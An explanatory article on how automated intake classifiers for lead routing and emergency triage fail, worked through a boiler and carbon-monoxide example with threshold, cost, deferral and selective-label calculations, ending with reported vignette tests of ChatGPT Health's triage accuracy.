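# Overreliance on Automated Classification in Lead Routing and Triage: How It Fails and How to Design Human Review

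## What intake classifiers do and where people enter the process

An intake classifier is software that assigns an incoming case a category, an urgency level or a score that affects where the case goes next. Banks use one for fraud reports, ambulance services for emergency calls, call centres for customer calls of almost any kind, and sales departments for leads, meaning people or firms that have shown some interest in buying. All of them receive more enquiries than their staff can handle at once. Rating urgency is unnecessary when nobody has to wait, as the systematic review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (2011) points out about hospitals. The classification matters most at the handoff, when a case closes or passes to a person, a team or an outside body, with consequences that are hard to undo.

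### One enquiry, from message to handoff

Suppose a householder fills in a heating company's contact form on a Friday evening: "Our boiler keeps cutting out and we've all had headaches since Wednesday. It's fifteen years old, so could someone give me a price for a new one?" A faulty boiler can give off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell, and headaches are an early symptom of poisoning. The message is therefore a sales enquiry and possibly an emergency, though the householder has asked only about the price.

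A typed message can be processed as it is. If the householder had telephoned, a speech recogniser would first have turned the call into text, and an error in transcribing "headaches" would have affected every later step.

Next the program extracts features, the properties of the message that it will use. *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing* (Chu-Carroll and Carpenter, 1999) describes this step unusually clearly for telephone calls to a bank. The program reduced each word to its root, removed common words on a "stop list", and kept the remaining content words and short sequences of them. In the boiler message, "headaches" would become "headache", "boiler" and "price" would stay, and "our" would be removed. Many stop lists also include "all", and removing it would lose the fact that the whole household has headaches, which is more alarming than one person having a headache.

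The program computes a score from the features. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter represented each of 23 bank departments as a vector, a long list of numbers, built from the words of earlier callers to that department. They converted each new request into a vector too and measured which departments' vectors were close to it. Another common method, logistic regression, adds up a weight for every feature and converts the total, s, into a probability between 0 and 1 by the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In an example with invented weights for urgency, the total starts at −4 because few messages to a heating company are urgent. A boiler that cuts out adds 1 and a headache adds 3. A request for a price subtracts 1, because people who asked for prices in the past seldom had an emergency. A message with all three features totals −1, so p is about 0.27.

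Whether 0.27 is enough depends on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case or passes it on. At a threshold of 0.2, the boiler message becomes a flagged case, one the classifier marks as urgent, risky or valuable. At 0.3, it becomes a cleared case, one the classifier marks as routine, low-risk or low-value, and which therefore waits or closes. Somebody at the company has to choose the threshold, and either choice has drawbacks. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing* (1997), described this trade-off for a telephone router at AT&T, where a strict threshold sends human agents calls that the machine could have handled, and a lax one lets more misrouted calls through.

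Many systems add a deferral rule, under which the classifier passes uncertain cases to a person instead of deciding them. *Unsupervised Spoken Utterance Classification* (2021) describes as typical a call-routing design in which calls with low confidence scores go to a "human intent analyst", who works out what the caller wants. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's router could also question the caller. It routed the call if exactly one department matched, transferred the caller to an operator if none did, and tried to ask a question if several did. Somebody who said only "car loans" needed such a question because different departments handled new and existing loans. A useful question for the householder would be whether the headaches ease when people leave the house.

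The case then joins a queue. *The relevance of lead prioritization* (González-Flores, Rubiano-Moreno and Sosa-Gómez, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements in sales software: a list of scored leads from which the salesperson picks, and a queue that assigns leads in an order set by business rules. At the heating company, the emergency queue rings an on-call engineer, while nobody opens the sales queue until Monday. A clerk may or may not look at the message before the handoff. Depending on the queue, an engineer then tells the family to switch off the boiler and get outside, or the company sends them a brochure.

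### Intent, urgency and value

Intent classification identifies what the person wants. For the boiler message, "request for a quotation" would be a correct label. The labels usually come from a closed list. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) uses data from calls handled through the telephone company Dialpad. One task is to choose the purpose of a call from 30 fixed labels, and another is to match a customer's remark to an intent from a list of 4 to 21 supplied with the remark.

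Urgency classification estimates how soon a person needs help. The Australasian Triage Scale, as the review *Drinking from the Holy Grail* describes it, has five priorities with maximum waits of 0, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. It measures urgency, which is not quite the same as severity, since a patient with an incurable disease may be gravely ill and still not need a doctor within ten minutes. Online services often use fewer, broader levels. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) covers sorting patients' messages into self-care, urgent review by a clinician and emergency referral.

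Risk or value scoring predicts an outcome, such as whether a transaction will turn out to be fraudulent or a lead will end in a sale. González-Flores and colleagues reproduce the hand-made points table of a firm that sells design software to other businesses. A request for a quote earned 30 points, a download from the website 10, and a visit to more than one page 5. A householder who had done all three would score 45, and the headaches would add no points.

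A company that routes only on intent or value can therefore get the label right and still leave a family in danger over the weekend. Before asking how accurate its classifier is, the company has to ask which of these judgements the classifier makes and whether the handoff should depend on that judgement.

### From triage charts to language models

People used written rules for this work long before they used software. American emergency departments introduced triage, the rating of patients by clinical urgency, in the 1950s. Several countries have developed formal scales since the early 1990s, including Australia, which introduced its scale in 1994. In Manchester, around 20 senior emergency doctors and nurses responded to what clinicians saw as chaos by drawing up flowcharts that lead from a patient's main symptom to one of five categories. The system first appeared in print in 1996, according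 to the review *Manchester Triage System* (2026). A heating company could write a similar rule that treats a boiler fault plus a headache as an emergency. Anyone can read such a rule and challenge it, but if its author thought only of "headache", it will miss a customer who writes "dizzy".

Touch-tone telephone menus also applied fixed rules, but left the classifying to the caller. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter complained that a bank customer who wanted the balance on a car loan might have to get through four or five nested menus. The AT&T router instead asked "How may I help you?" and classified whatever the caller said. Its developers had about 10,000 recorded openings of calls, each labelled by a person as one of 14 call types or "other", and the program learned from them which fragments of speech went with which type. In the statistical approach generally, people supply labelled examples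 and an algorithm finds the weights. The model also learns any habits in the labelling. If the heating company's clerks have always filed messages like the householder's under "quotation", a model that learns from their files will do the same.

The method soon moved from speech to text. *Message Classification in the Call Center* (Busemann, Schmeier and Arens, 2000) described a commercial system that classified customers' e-mails and suggested solutions to a human agent. Lead scoring went through a similar change. *The state of lead scoring models and their impact on sales performance* (Wu, Andreev and Benyoucef, 2023), a review of 44 studies published between 2005 and 2022, divides the field into traditional models, which rely on the experience of salespeople and marketers, and predictive models, which learn from data.

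Large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text, can classify cases from written instructions without labelled examples from the organisation. *DispatchMAS* (2025) lists earlier projects that used them to rate the urgency of emergency calls and to summarise what callers told dispatchers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the British bank NatWest that questions customers in a chat and sorts their cases into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Its instructions have separate parts for the system's role, standards of behaviour, the order of questioning and prohibitions. A second model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs that customer to another channel, such as a specialist telephone line. When policy changes, staff can rewrite the instructions instead of collecting new examples.

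Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty, so a confidence threshold based on those estimates is of little use. One substitute is to run two models on the same message and send it to a person when the models disagree.

### Four places for a person

People can enter this process at several points, and "human in the loop" covers nearly all of them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a sharper distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate", like a clerk who must click before the boiler message moves. A "switch" can redirect the process, but the output takes effect if they do nothing, as when a clerk has ten minutes to veto the transfer to sales.

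People have the fullest role when they make the decision themselves with the score in view. The clerk opens the message, sees a score of 0.27 beside it and picks a queue. The system doesn't suggest a queue, so the clerk has to form some view of the case, although the score may influence that view before the clerk reads the message.

A clerk who approves a recommendation sees a prompt like "Send to sales: confirm?" This clerk is also a gate, and the two jobs might look identical on an organisation chart, but this one can be done with just a click. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement is still a necessary part of the process but provides no oversight.

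Reviewing only flagged cases saves far more labour. The clerk can stop a needless emergency call-out, but at a threshold of 0.3 the boiler message never reaches the clerk's screen. The clerk can therefore correct false alarms but can't catch missed emergencies unless somebody also checks a sample of the cleared cases. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* proposes a workflow that allows for this. Urgent and emergency labels always go to a person, and future systems might accept a self-care label when two models agree on it, but only under audit.

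Where staff handle only appeals, the customer has to find the mistake. The householder has received a polite acknowledgement and the promise of a call on Monday, so sees no reason to complain. Baum and Laux distinguish human involvement by whether a person can step in before the output takes effect. A later review can change how the company treats future messages, but not what happened to this one.

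One employee may hold two of these positions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that the same person can fill. Baum and Laux accept that one person can do both but expect problems, because a clerk who keeps the process running may not be detached enough to judge it. If a small company has no alternative, they suggest that someone at another level review the overall pattern of decisions.

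### Errors and reliance

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. If the family is breathing carbon monoxide, clearing the message is under-triage. If they only have colds, an emergency visit at midnight is over-triage, and it makes the engineer unavailable to someone else. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it clears. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but never the reverse. A clerk working through flagged messages more directly experiences the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent. This share falls as emergencies become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

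*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For intake work, the definition of overreliance should also require that the person could have known better. A clerk who confirms "sales, routine" while the sentence about headaches is on the screen has overrelied. If the screen shows only the label and a telephone number, the same mistake is not overreliance, because the clerk has nothing to check the label against, and the remedy is to change the screen.

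Reliance in this sense is a behavior, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. They note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. The clerk may distrust the software and still confirm its suggestion because forty other messages are waiting.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The idea developed in research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka names two kinds of error that follow from it. An error of commission is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite that information. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The boiler message could lead to either error, depending on the design of the screen. The clerk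 makes an error of commission by agreeing when the software recommends the sales queue. If the screen instead shows all incoming messages, with emergencies in red, the clerk could skim past this one because it is not red, which is an error of omission.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. The clerk who stops reading before "headaches" shows the weak form. The clerk who reads it, briefly doubts the classification and concludes that the system must have taken it into account shows the strong form, and telling that clerk to read more carefully would not help. Both forms require that the person could have consulted the contrary evidence, and they would also exclude errors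 caused by an unreasonable workload. By that standard, a clerk who never receives cleared messages cannot show automation bias towards them, since the company left those messages out of the clerk's review when it designed the process.

Clerks can also rely on the classifier too little, which is called underreliance or "disuse". Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the software flags the message, but the clerk sends it to sales unread after spending the week on flagged messages from people who called their paperwork a headache. Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for the habit of discounting a program's advice after seeing it err, even when the program does better than people. The clerk's decision is an override, a human decision that departs from the classifier's output. A colleague who correctly moves the same message out of the sales queue at a threshold of 0.3 also makes an override, and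 a log that records only the number of overrides would count the two decisions alike.

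## What probability and decision theory predict about misrouting and review

Suppose the heating company operates nationally and receives 10,000 enquiries a week, of which 100 are urgent. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. From these four numbers, we can calculate how many emergencies the company will miss and how many of those a reviewer could catch, without knowing how the software works. The numbers are invented, so the results don't show how often real systems err.

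### One week of enquiries

The classifier flags 85 of the 100 urgent enquiries and clears the other 15. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 enquiries that are not urgent, which adds 495 false alarms.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 495 | 580 |
| Cleared | 15 | 9,405 | 9,420 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 85/580, or 14.7%. A clerk reading the flagged cases finds nearly six false alarms for each urgent case, because non-urgent enquiries outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1. Among the cleared cases, 1 in 628 is urgent, so anyone auditing them at random would read 628 on average to find one.

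The classifier handles 94.9% of all enquiries correctly. A program that cleared everything would handle 99% correctly but miss every emergency. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) object to accuracy as a measure in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, partly because it treats the two kinds of error as equally serious.

If a clerk reads all 580 flagged cases before the handoff, even perfect review leaves the 15 misses in place, because they are all among the 9,420 cleared messages. A clerk who wrongly dismisses 10% of the true flags misses another 8.5 emergencies in an average week, which raises the total to 23.5. The sensitivity of the whole process is then the product of the sensitivities of the two steps, 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. Reviewing only flagged cases cannot raise it above 85%.

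The clerk's review also prevents unnecessary emergency visits. If the same clerk correctly dismisses 90% of the false alarms, 49.5 false alarms and 76.5 real emergencies go through, so 61% of the emergency visits are necessary instead of 15%. Whether that is worth 8.5 more missed emergencies depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit.

### Setting the threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of treating a non-urgent case as urgent and C_FN the cost of clearing an urgent one. If a case has probability p of being urgent, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and clearing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

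p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this argument to Elkan. If a missed emergency is as bad as 19 needless call-outs, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The householder's boiler message, at 0.27, is far above it. A threshold of 0.3, which would treat that message as routine, makes sense only if a missed emergency is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless call-out. Flores and colleagues give a more general version, in which each cost is the difference between the costs of a wrong and a right decision about the same case, since even a justified call-out has to be paid for.

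A company can test its threshold against results. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a classifier improves on flagging no cases only if the share of urgent cases among those it flags exceeds the threshold. It improves on flagging every case only if the share among those it clears is below the threshold. The heating company's classifier passes both tests at a threshold of 0.05, since 14.7% of the enquiries it flags and 0.16% of those it clears are urgent. If a missed emergency were more than 627 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier would fail the second test, and the company would do better to treat every enquiry as urgent.

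It probably couldn't, because the formula assumes that somebody is free to deal with every flagged case. Suppose the engineers can handle 300 a week. With 580 flags, the backlog grows by 280 every week. The company can instead raise the threshold until only 300 cases exceed it. In general, if N cases arrive and staff can handle K, the capacity threshold t_K is the score at which

N × P(score ≥ t_K) = K,

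and the company has to use whichever threshold is higher, this one or the cost-based one. If the 300th-highest score is 0.10, the company is acting as if a missed emergency were worth nine needless call-outs, although its managers might say nineteen if anyone asked them.

The same shift appears if the formula accounts for staff time. Let w be the harm that the time spent on this case could have prevented elsewhere. The expected harm from flagging becomes (1 − p) × C_FP + w, and the threshold becomes (C_FP + w) / (C_FP + C_FN). With C_FP = 1 and C_FN = 19, a w of 1 raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) also adapts Elkan's threshold to limited resources.

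The value of w is low on a quiet morning and high during a cold snap, so no fixed threshold can be right for both. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, make this argument about social media, citing Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. A fixed threshold overloads reviewers when many doubtful posts arrive, and when few arrive, it lets through mistakes that idle reviewers could have prevented. Lykouris and Weng would send a post to a person if the harm that review could avoid outweighs the delay it causes for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

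### How long cleared cases wait

A missed emergency is less serious if someone reads the message ten minutes later anyway. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate such delays for software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's list. The authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses these products, but they point out that the mathematics applies to any queue sorted by a yes-or-no classifier. If W₊ is the average wait of flagged cases and W₋ that of cleared cases, the average wait of the truly urgent ones is

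sensitivity × W₊ + (1 − sensitivity) × W₋.

In their simplest model, one person reads all the cases and sets aside a cleared case whenever a flagged one arrives. If that person needs ten minutes per case on average, is busy 95% of the time and receives the heating company's mix of enquiries, cases wait an average of 190 minutes without a classifier. With one, flagged cases wait about 35 seconds on average and cleared cases 202 minutes. The average wait for urgent cases falls to 31 minutes, but hardly any of them wait close to 31 minutes. Most get attention almost at once, while the 15% that the classifier misses wait on average about 12 minutes longer than they would have without it.

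False alarms lengthen that delay. If specificity fell to 70%, the clerk would keep stopping to deal with false alarms, and cleared cases would wait about four and a half hours. In an office where the clerk is busy only 30% of the time, cases wait about four minutes without sorting, so sorting can save little time. Thompson and colleagues conclude that triage software is most useful in busy, short-staffed departments. Cases that the software misses also wait longest in those departments.

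Some urgent cases wait longer because the classifier wasn't built to detect them. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA model to departments that run several products at once, each built to find one condition. In its calculations for brain scans, patients with a targeted condition waited much less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. Ranking the conditions by urgency helped patients with the top-ranked conditions at the expense of those with lower-ranked ones. Similarly, at the heating company, a classifier trained to find gas leaks would delay a message about a frail customer with no heating.

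### Calibration and a changing mix of cases

The threshold formula works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if 5% of the cases it scores at 0.05 turn out to be urgent, and likewise for every other score. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. In the example, a program that scored every enquiry at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but could not sort anything. A classifier can also be useful even if it is badly calibrated in places. With a threshold of 0.05, scoring a case at 0.6 when its true probability is 0.9 doesn't change the decision. Flores and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on calibration in the range where the threshold might plausibly lie.

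Errors in that range do harm in both directions. Hoessly explains that when scores are too high, low-risk cases cross the threshold and dilute the flagged group, sometimes so much that flagging nobody would be better. Urgent cases go unflagged when scores are too low. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that cost-based thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident, and that ordinary cost-sensitive methods force a decision on every case, including doubtful ones.

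A classifier can also lose its calibration without any change to the software. Suppose a cold week brings 300 urgent enquiries among the 10,000 instead of 100, but urgent messages are worded as they always have been. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) calls this label shift and gives the example of a diagnostic program used where the disease is more or less common than in its training data. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the company misses 45 urgent enquiries instead of 15, and 1 in 206 cleared cases is urgent.

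Every score is now too low. A score p can be corrected by converting it to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying by the ratio of the new odds of urgency to the old, here (3/97)/(1/99), or about 3.06, and converting the result back to a probability. A score of 0.02 becomes 0.059. That message should be above the 0.05 threshold, but software still using last month's scores puts it below the threshold and clears it.

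AUC, a common measure of classifier quality, would not reveal the label shift. It is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, and *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains why label shift leaves it unchanged. The scores rank cases as well as before, but each score now corresponds to a different probability of urgency. The correction requires an estimate of the new rate of emergencies and scores that were calibrated to begin with. Alexandari and colleagues say that the scores of modern neural networks are not calibrated. The correction also cannot help if the messages themselves change, for instance because customers describe a fault in a new boiler in words absent from the classifier's training data.

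### When to pass a case to a person

So far the classifier has had to flag or clear every case. In 1970 Chow worked out when it should do neither, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in modern form. Suppose any error carries a penalty of 1 and passing the case to a person carries a penalty of c, which is less than 0.5. The best policy defers whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the classifier decides alone below 0.2 and above 0.8, and the boiler message at 0.27 goes to a clerk. The software only has to place each case on the correct side of the two cut-offs, so it doesn't need an exact probability.

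Chow's band is centred on 0.5 because both errors cost the same. If the costs differ, and a review costs C_R and always finds the right answer, deferral has the lowest expected cost when p is between C_R/C_FN and 1 − C_R/C_FP. If a missed emergency costs 19, a needless call-out 1 and a review 0.1, the band runs from about 0.005 to 0.9. A company that defers only cases scored near 0.5, because they seem uncertain, will leave out many of the low-scoring messages that are most worth reviewing.

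*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are substantially wrong.

It also doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Research on "learning to defer" compares the classifier's likely error with the person's on the same kind of case. If the software identifies 80% of boiler fault codes correctly and clerks identify 70%, the software's low confidence is no reason to hand the case to a clerk. But a clerk may be much better than the software at recognising that a customer is joking. To know which cases to send to clerks, the company needs records of how accurate the software and the clerks are on each type of case.

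*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the queue. Its full cost of deferring, M, includes the delay that one more case imposes on later ones. If an error costs C, the system should defer whenever its accuracy at the current confidence level is below 1 − M/C. If an error costs 10 and the queue is short, with M at 1, the system defers anything it would get right less than 90% of the time. When the queue is long and M has risen to 4, it defers only below 60%. The same message may therefore go to a person at nine in the morning but get an automatic answer at noon, which is efficient on average but could be hard to justify to the customer who wrote at noon.

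### Errors that never reach the records

To set any of these thresholds, the company needs to know how often its classifier is wrong. After a normal week, it knows that 85 flagged cases were urgent and 495 were not, but it doesn't know how many of the 9,420 cleared cases were urgent unless customers complain. If 150 of the cleared cases were urgent instead of 15, sensitivity would be 36% rather than 85%, and the company's records would look the same.

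This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcome data exist only for cases someone acted on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Courts want to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear or commit another crime, but they can observe this only for defendants who are released. Child abuse hotlines have the same problem, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), because outcomes appear only for reports that a screener passes on for investigation. In sales, leads that nobody contacts rarely result in recorded purchases.

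Acting on a case can also change its outcome, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats as a separate problem. If an engineer arrives before anyone falls ill, the file may show "no injury", making a correct flag look like a false alarm.

Statistical correction helps only under strong assumptions. The usual method gives extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the unrecorded ones, but if the classifier clears every message of a certain kind, the records contain no cases of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. When the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible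 performance instead of a single figure. From the heating company's records alone, sensitivity could be anywhere between 0.9% and 100%.

Retraining can make the gap worse. If the company files all cleared messages as "not urgent" and trains next year's model on them, the 15 emergencies missed each week become examples of routine enquiries. If many of those came from customers who wrote "dizzy" where others wrote "headache", the new model learns to associate "dizzy" with routine messages and clears messages containing it with more confidence.

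A system that underestimates its accuracy on some type of case sends those cases to people, whose answers reveal the mistake. Overestimates are harder to correct because the system stops sending those cases to people and so stops getting the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by having their program assume the worst about its accuracy until enough reviewed cases show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng also send some posts to reviewers solely to get a label, but allow only one such post in the queue at a time so that these posts don't use up the reviewers' time.

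Retraining a classifier on its own labels doesn't have to make its bias grow without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a dataset that grew by 5,000 images a round and included labels the classifier had produced. The initial data contained too many dogs, and the study tracked how often the model predicted "dog". The bias grew by less than the paper's theoretical limit, which depends on how badly calibrated the model is, and the process stayed stable. That is mildly reassuring for companies with well-calibrated classifiers, although a company with selective labels will struggle to find out whether its classifier is well calibrated.

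### When a second judgement helps

Review changes some wrong outputs into right ones and some right outputs into wrong ones. It is worthwhile if

(false alarms stopped × C_FP) + (missed emergencies recovered × C_FN)

is greater than

(true flags dismissed × C_FN) + (routine cases wrongly escalated × C_FP) + the cost of the reviewer's time.

When the clerk sees only flagged cases, the review can't recover missed emergencies or wrongly escalate routine calls, so those two terms drop out. The clerk in the example, who is right 90% of the time, stops 445.5 false alarms and dismisses 8.5 real emergencies. Leaving aside the clerk's time, the review is worthwhile if a missed emergency is less than about 52 times as bad as a needless call-out. At 19 to 1, it is well worth having. At 100 to 1, with the same clerk, the company would be better off sending an engineer to all 580 addresses.

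Letting the clerk read everything could help more, provided the clerk and the classifier make different mistakes. If the classifier misses 15% of emergencies, the clerk misses 10%, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1.5 of every 100 emergencies. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of combining independent judgements. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent ones raise it to 83.1%.

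The clerk's and the classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent when both work from the same material. Suppose that in 5 of the 100 urgent calls the speech recogniser has garbled the word "headaches", and that the clerk reads the transcript instead of listening to the recording. Both miss those five. Even if their other errors are independent and their overall miss rates are still 15% and 10%, both now miss about 5.5 emergencies, nearly four times as many as before. Testing the clerk and the classifier separately would not reveal the increase.

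*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found such overlap in practice. Errors by people and language models were positively correlated, strongly on a set of forecasting questions and more weakly on a set of social-science studies. Prompting the models to correct human errors, argue the contrary view or use different information did not reliably remove the correlation. Giving the clerk the recording seems more promising than prompting the software to differ from the clerk.

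Amin and colleagues describe the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. They measure redundancy as the share of a program's clues that the person using it already has. They study a misuse called "correlation neglect", in which the person treats the program's agreement as independent confirmation even though both rely on the same evidence. Their model covers estimating a quantity, not making a yes-or-no decision. In it, a person who makes this mistake still benefits from any program if less than half of its clues are redundant. If more than half are redundant, a weak program makes the person's estimates worse. In one example with 67% redundancy, the program must be about two-thirds as precise as the person for its advice to help.

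Clerks can't solve the problem just by knowing how confident to be. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that when people and programs all give calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for combining these into yes-or-no answers will sometimes be less accurate than the worst participant, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This applies both to averaging the probabilities and to siding with whoever is more confident. Calibration describes each participant separately, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on the messages where they give particular combinations of probabilities. For example, 60% of the messages a clerk rates 0.6 may be urgent, and the same may be true of a classifier, even if none of the messages that both rate 0.6 are urgent.

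Under the theorem, the only safe arrangement is for one party to decide and the other to override only when certain. For example, a clerk could cancel a call-out because the message says "test, please ignore". To go beyond this arrangement, the company needs data on how clerks and the classifier perform together on the same cases. The theorem also assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious, and it shows only that calibration can't guarantee the success of combined judgement, not that combined judgement usually fails.

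### What the models leave out about behaviour

In most of these calculations, the reviewer's error rate is fixed, and in some it is zero. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always answer correctly, and Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always discovers how harmful a post is. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) is more realistic because it allows a reviewer's performance to change as work accumulates.

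Reviewers' performance can also depend on the classifier output they have just seen. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions where human help was most needed. They adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. These were not triage decisions, so the rates may not carry over to intake work. If clerks treated flags the same way, they would stop about 193 of the 495 false alarms but dismiss nearly 20 of the 85 real emergencies. At 19 to 1, the review that earlier looked well worth having would do more harm than good.

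The formulas can show how much such a change in behaviour matters, but they can't predict it. They don't account for whether the clerk reads the message before or after seeing the label, or how closely anyone reads the next flagged case after thirty false alarms in a row.

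## Tests of classifiers on constructed cases

A company's records rarely show how many urgent cases its classifier has cleared. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing cases, or vignettes, and having experts settle the correct answers beforehand. They can then count errors among cleared cases as easily as among flagged ones. They can also change a single detail, such as a remark by the patient's friend, and see whether the classification changes.

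Most of the tests described here are medical, and most examine large language models. The heating company could write variants of the boiler message to check its own classifier for several kinds of error that these tests point to.

| Error mode | A test the company could run |
|---|---|
| Errors at the extremes | Include obvious emergencies and trivial requests, and count the errors in each group separately |
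| Anchoring on a bystander | Add "my brother-in-law says it's nothing" |
| Naming a danger and discounting it | Ask for an explanation and compare it with the label |
| Inconsistent safety alerts | Report a smell of gas with and without irrelevant details |
| Fixing on the main request | Put the headaches before the request for a price, then after it |
| Sensitivity to wording | Rewrite the message as anxious, joking, misspelt or in dialect |
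| Overconfidence | Compare the scores of right and wrong answers |
| Requests outside the categories | Send a job application or a solicitor's letter |
| Failure to ask | Leave out the headaches and see whether the software asks about symptoms |

### Errors at the extremes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives the public medical guidance, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests or heart rate. They presented each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 prompts. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had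 commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance.

Each prompt required one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided which answers were right. For half of the vignettes, the "clear" cases, they accepted only one. For the "edge" cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers. The results for the clear cases were:

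| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's abstract places the most dangerous failures at the two extremes, with 35% and 48% in brackets after them. The table shows that these are rates of correct answers, but epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents them as error rates. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) incorrectly states that the software wrongly told 64.8% of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care. The software sent no non-urgent patients to an emergency department and usually recommended an ordinary appointment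 for them.

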